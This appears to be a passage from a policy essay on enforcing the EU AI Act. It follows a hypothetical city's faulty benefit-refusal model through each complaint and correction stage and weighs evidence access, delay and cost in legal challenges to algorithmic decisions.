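Suppose that in January 2028 the invented city starts using a new model, trained on past cases, to decide which benefit applicants to refuse. The model wrongly refuses 50 people a month. A tenants' group notices and wants the city to stop using the model, but its complaint can stall at every stage.

1. **Finding evidence.** The group needs to know that a model was involved and that its refusals were wrong. If the city hasn't registered the model, the group may see only forty unrelated refusal letters.
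2. **Complaining.** The authority has to take the complaint into account. Article 85 sets no deadline for a reply.
3. **Evaluating the model.** The authority must first find sufficient reason to think that the model presents a risk. Article 79 doesn't limit how long the evaluation takes.
4. **Ordering a correction.** The supplier gets up to 15 working days, and may repair the model instead of ending its use.
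5. **Forcing the issue.** If the supplier does too little, the authority can recall the model provisionally. The Commission and authorities in other countries then have three months to object.
6. **Doing without the model.** The city needs caseworkers who can judge claims themselves.

Only two of these stages have a firm deadline. If the authority's evaluation takes eight months, the city will wrongly refuse 400 people in that time and about 35 more in the 15 working days that follow. The order would not reopen those refusals. Applicants would have to appeal, or the city would have to choose to review the refusals itself.

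The first stage may be the hardest. *Beyond Explanation* sorts employment disputes by how much evidence the challengers could get and how the case ended. Drivers who challenged Uber and Lyft over losing their accounts got no access to evidence and lost, because their contracts required private arbitration. Workers who challenged Deliveroo in Italy got partial access to evidence and had more success. The Idaho case, in which the plaintiffs' experts saw the formula, fits this pattern.

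The classification is rough, though. It counts Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool as a success with full access to evidence, although only people inside Amazon had that access. It counts the state audit of New York's hiring law as an achieved remedy, even though the audit found the law was barely working. Cases with good evidence may also succeed partly because they were stronger to begin with.

A system built on a general-purpose model can add another stage if the same company made both. The AI Office then supervises that company, while the national authority still supervises the city that uses the system. A national authority that suspects the company can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. During the investigation, the company can see much of the AI Office's file, but the Omnibus does not give the group that complained the same right.

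A group in this position would be wise to use several routes at once. While the authority considers the complaint, a legal aid lawyer could appeal individual refusals, and the group could ask an equality body for help, because these bodies can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. The group could also ask the city council what caseworkers would do if the model became unavailable the next day.

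### Cost, delay and strategic litigation

The most common objection is that these duties cost too much. European Union lawmakers accepted a version of it in the Omnibus, where they described the burden of the AI Act as heavier than expected. Suppliers were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply, and many countries had not set up the authorities meant to check compliance. Making a small company guess at the rules and then rebuild its product a year later would have been expensive, with little benefit to anyone.

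This is a good argument for having standards ready before enforcing them, but a weaker one against reversibility, because some of the most useful measures need no technical standard. An office can already store the inputs behind its decisions, check a random sample each month and give caseworkers practice. In the invented city, the monthly sample alone would have prevented most of the loss.

Postponement also gives offices 16 more months to install systems that then count as existing ones. Public systems remain exempt until 2030, and private ones until a major redesign. By the time the rules apply to them, the staff who could do the work by hand may have left. Lawmakers already know the risks and have chosen to act after the systems are in place, so they don't have the excuse of ignorance that Collingridge's dilemma allows. They could have avoided part of this problem by postponing only the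 duties that depended on missing standards.

Others worry that groups will use the law to attract publicity or to fight a technology that works well enough. Anyone can complain under Article 85, including a supplier's competitors. If an authority received 400 complaints a year and each took ten working days to examine, it would need about 18 full-time staff to handle them. An employer might also drop a good system to avoid the expense of a lawsuit. False alarms of this kind are what made unreliable critics so harmful in the city's example.

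The complaint procedure guards against this fairly well, because a complaint doesn't stop anything until an authority has examined the system. Lawsuits put more pressure on a defendant before a court has decided who is right. The Representative Actions Directive therefore generally makes the losing side pay the winner's costs, and has rules to stop funders from steering a case against the consumers' interests. Companies can also act strategically, by withholding a manual or by appealing every order until their customers can no longer manage without the product.

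Choosing a case for its wider effect is also often the only way to correct a fault for everyone. In Australia, Robodebt continued despite successful individual appeals. Victoria Legal Aid's test cases helped end it because they put the whole method at risk.
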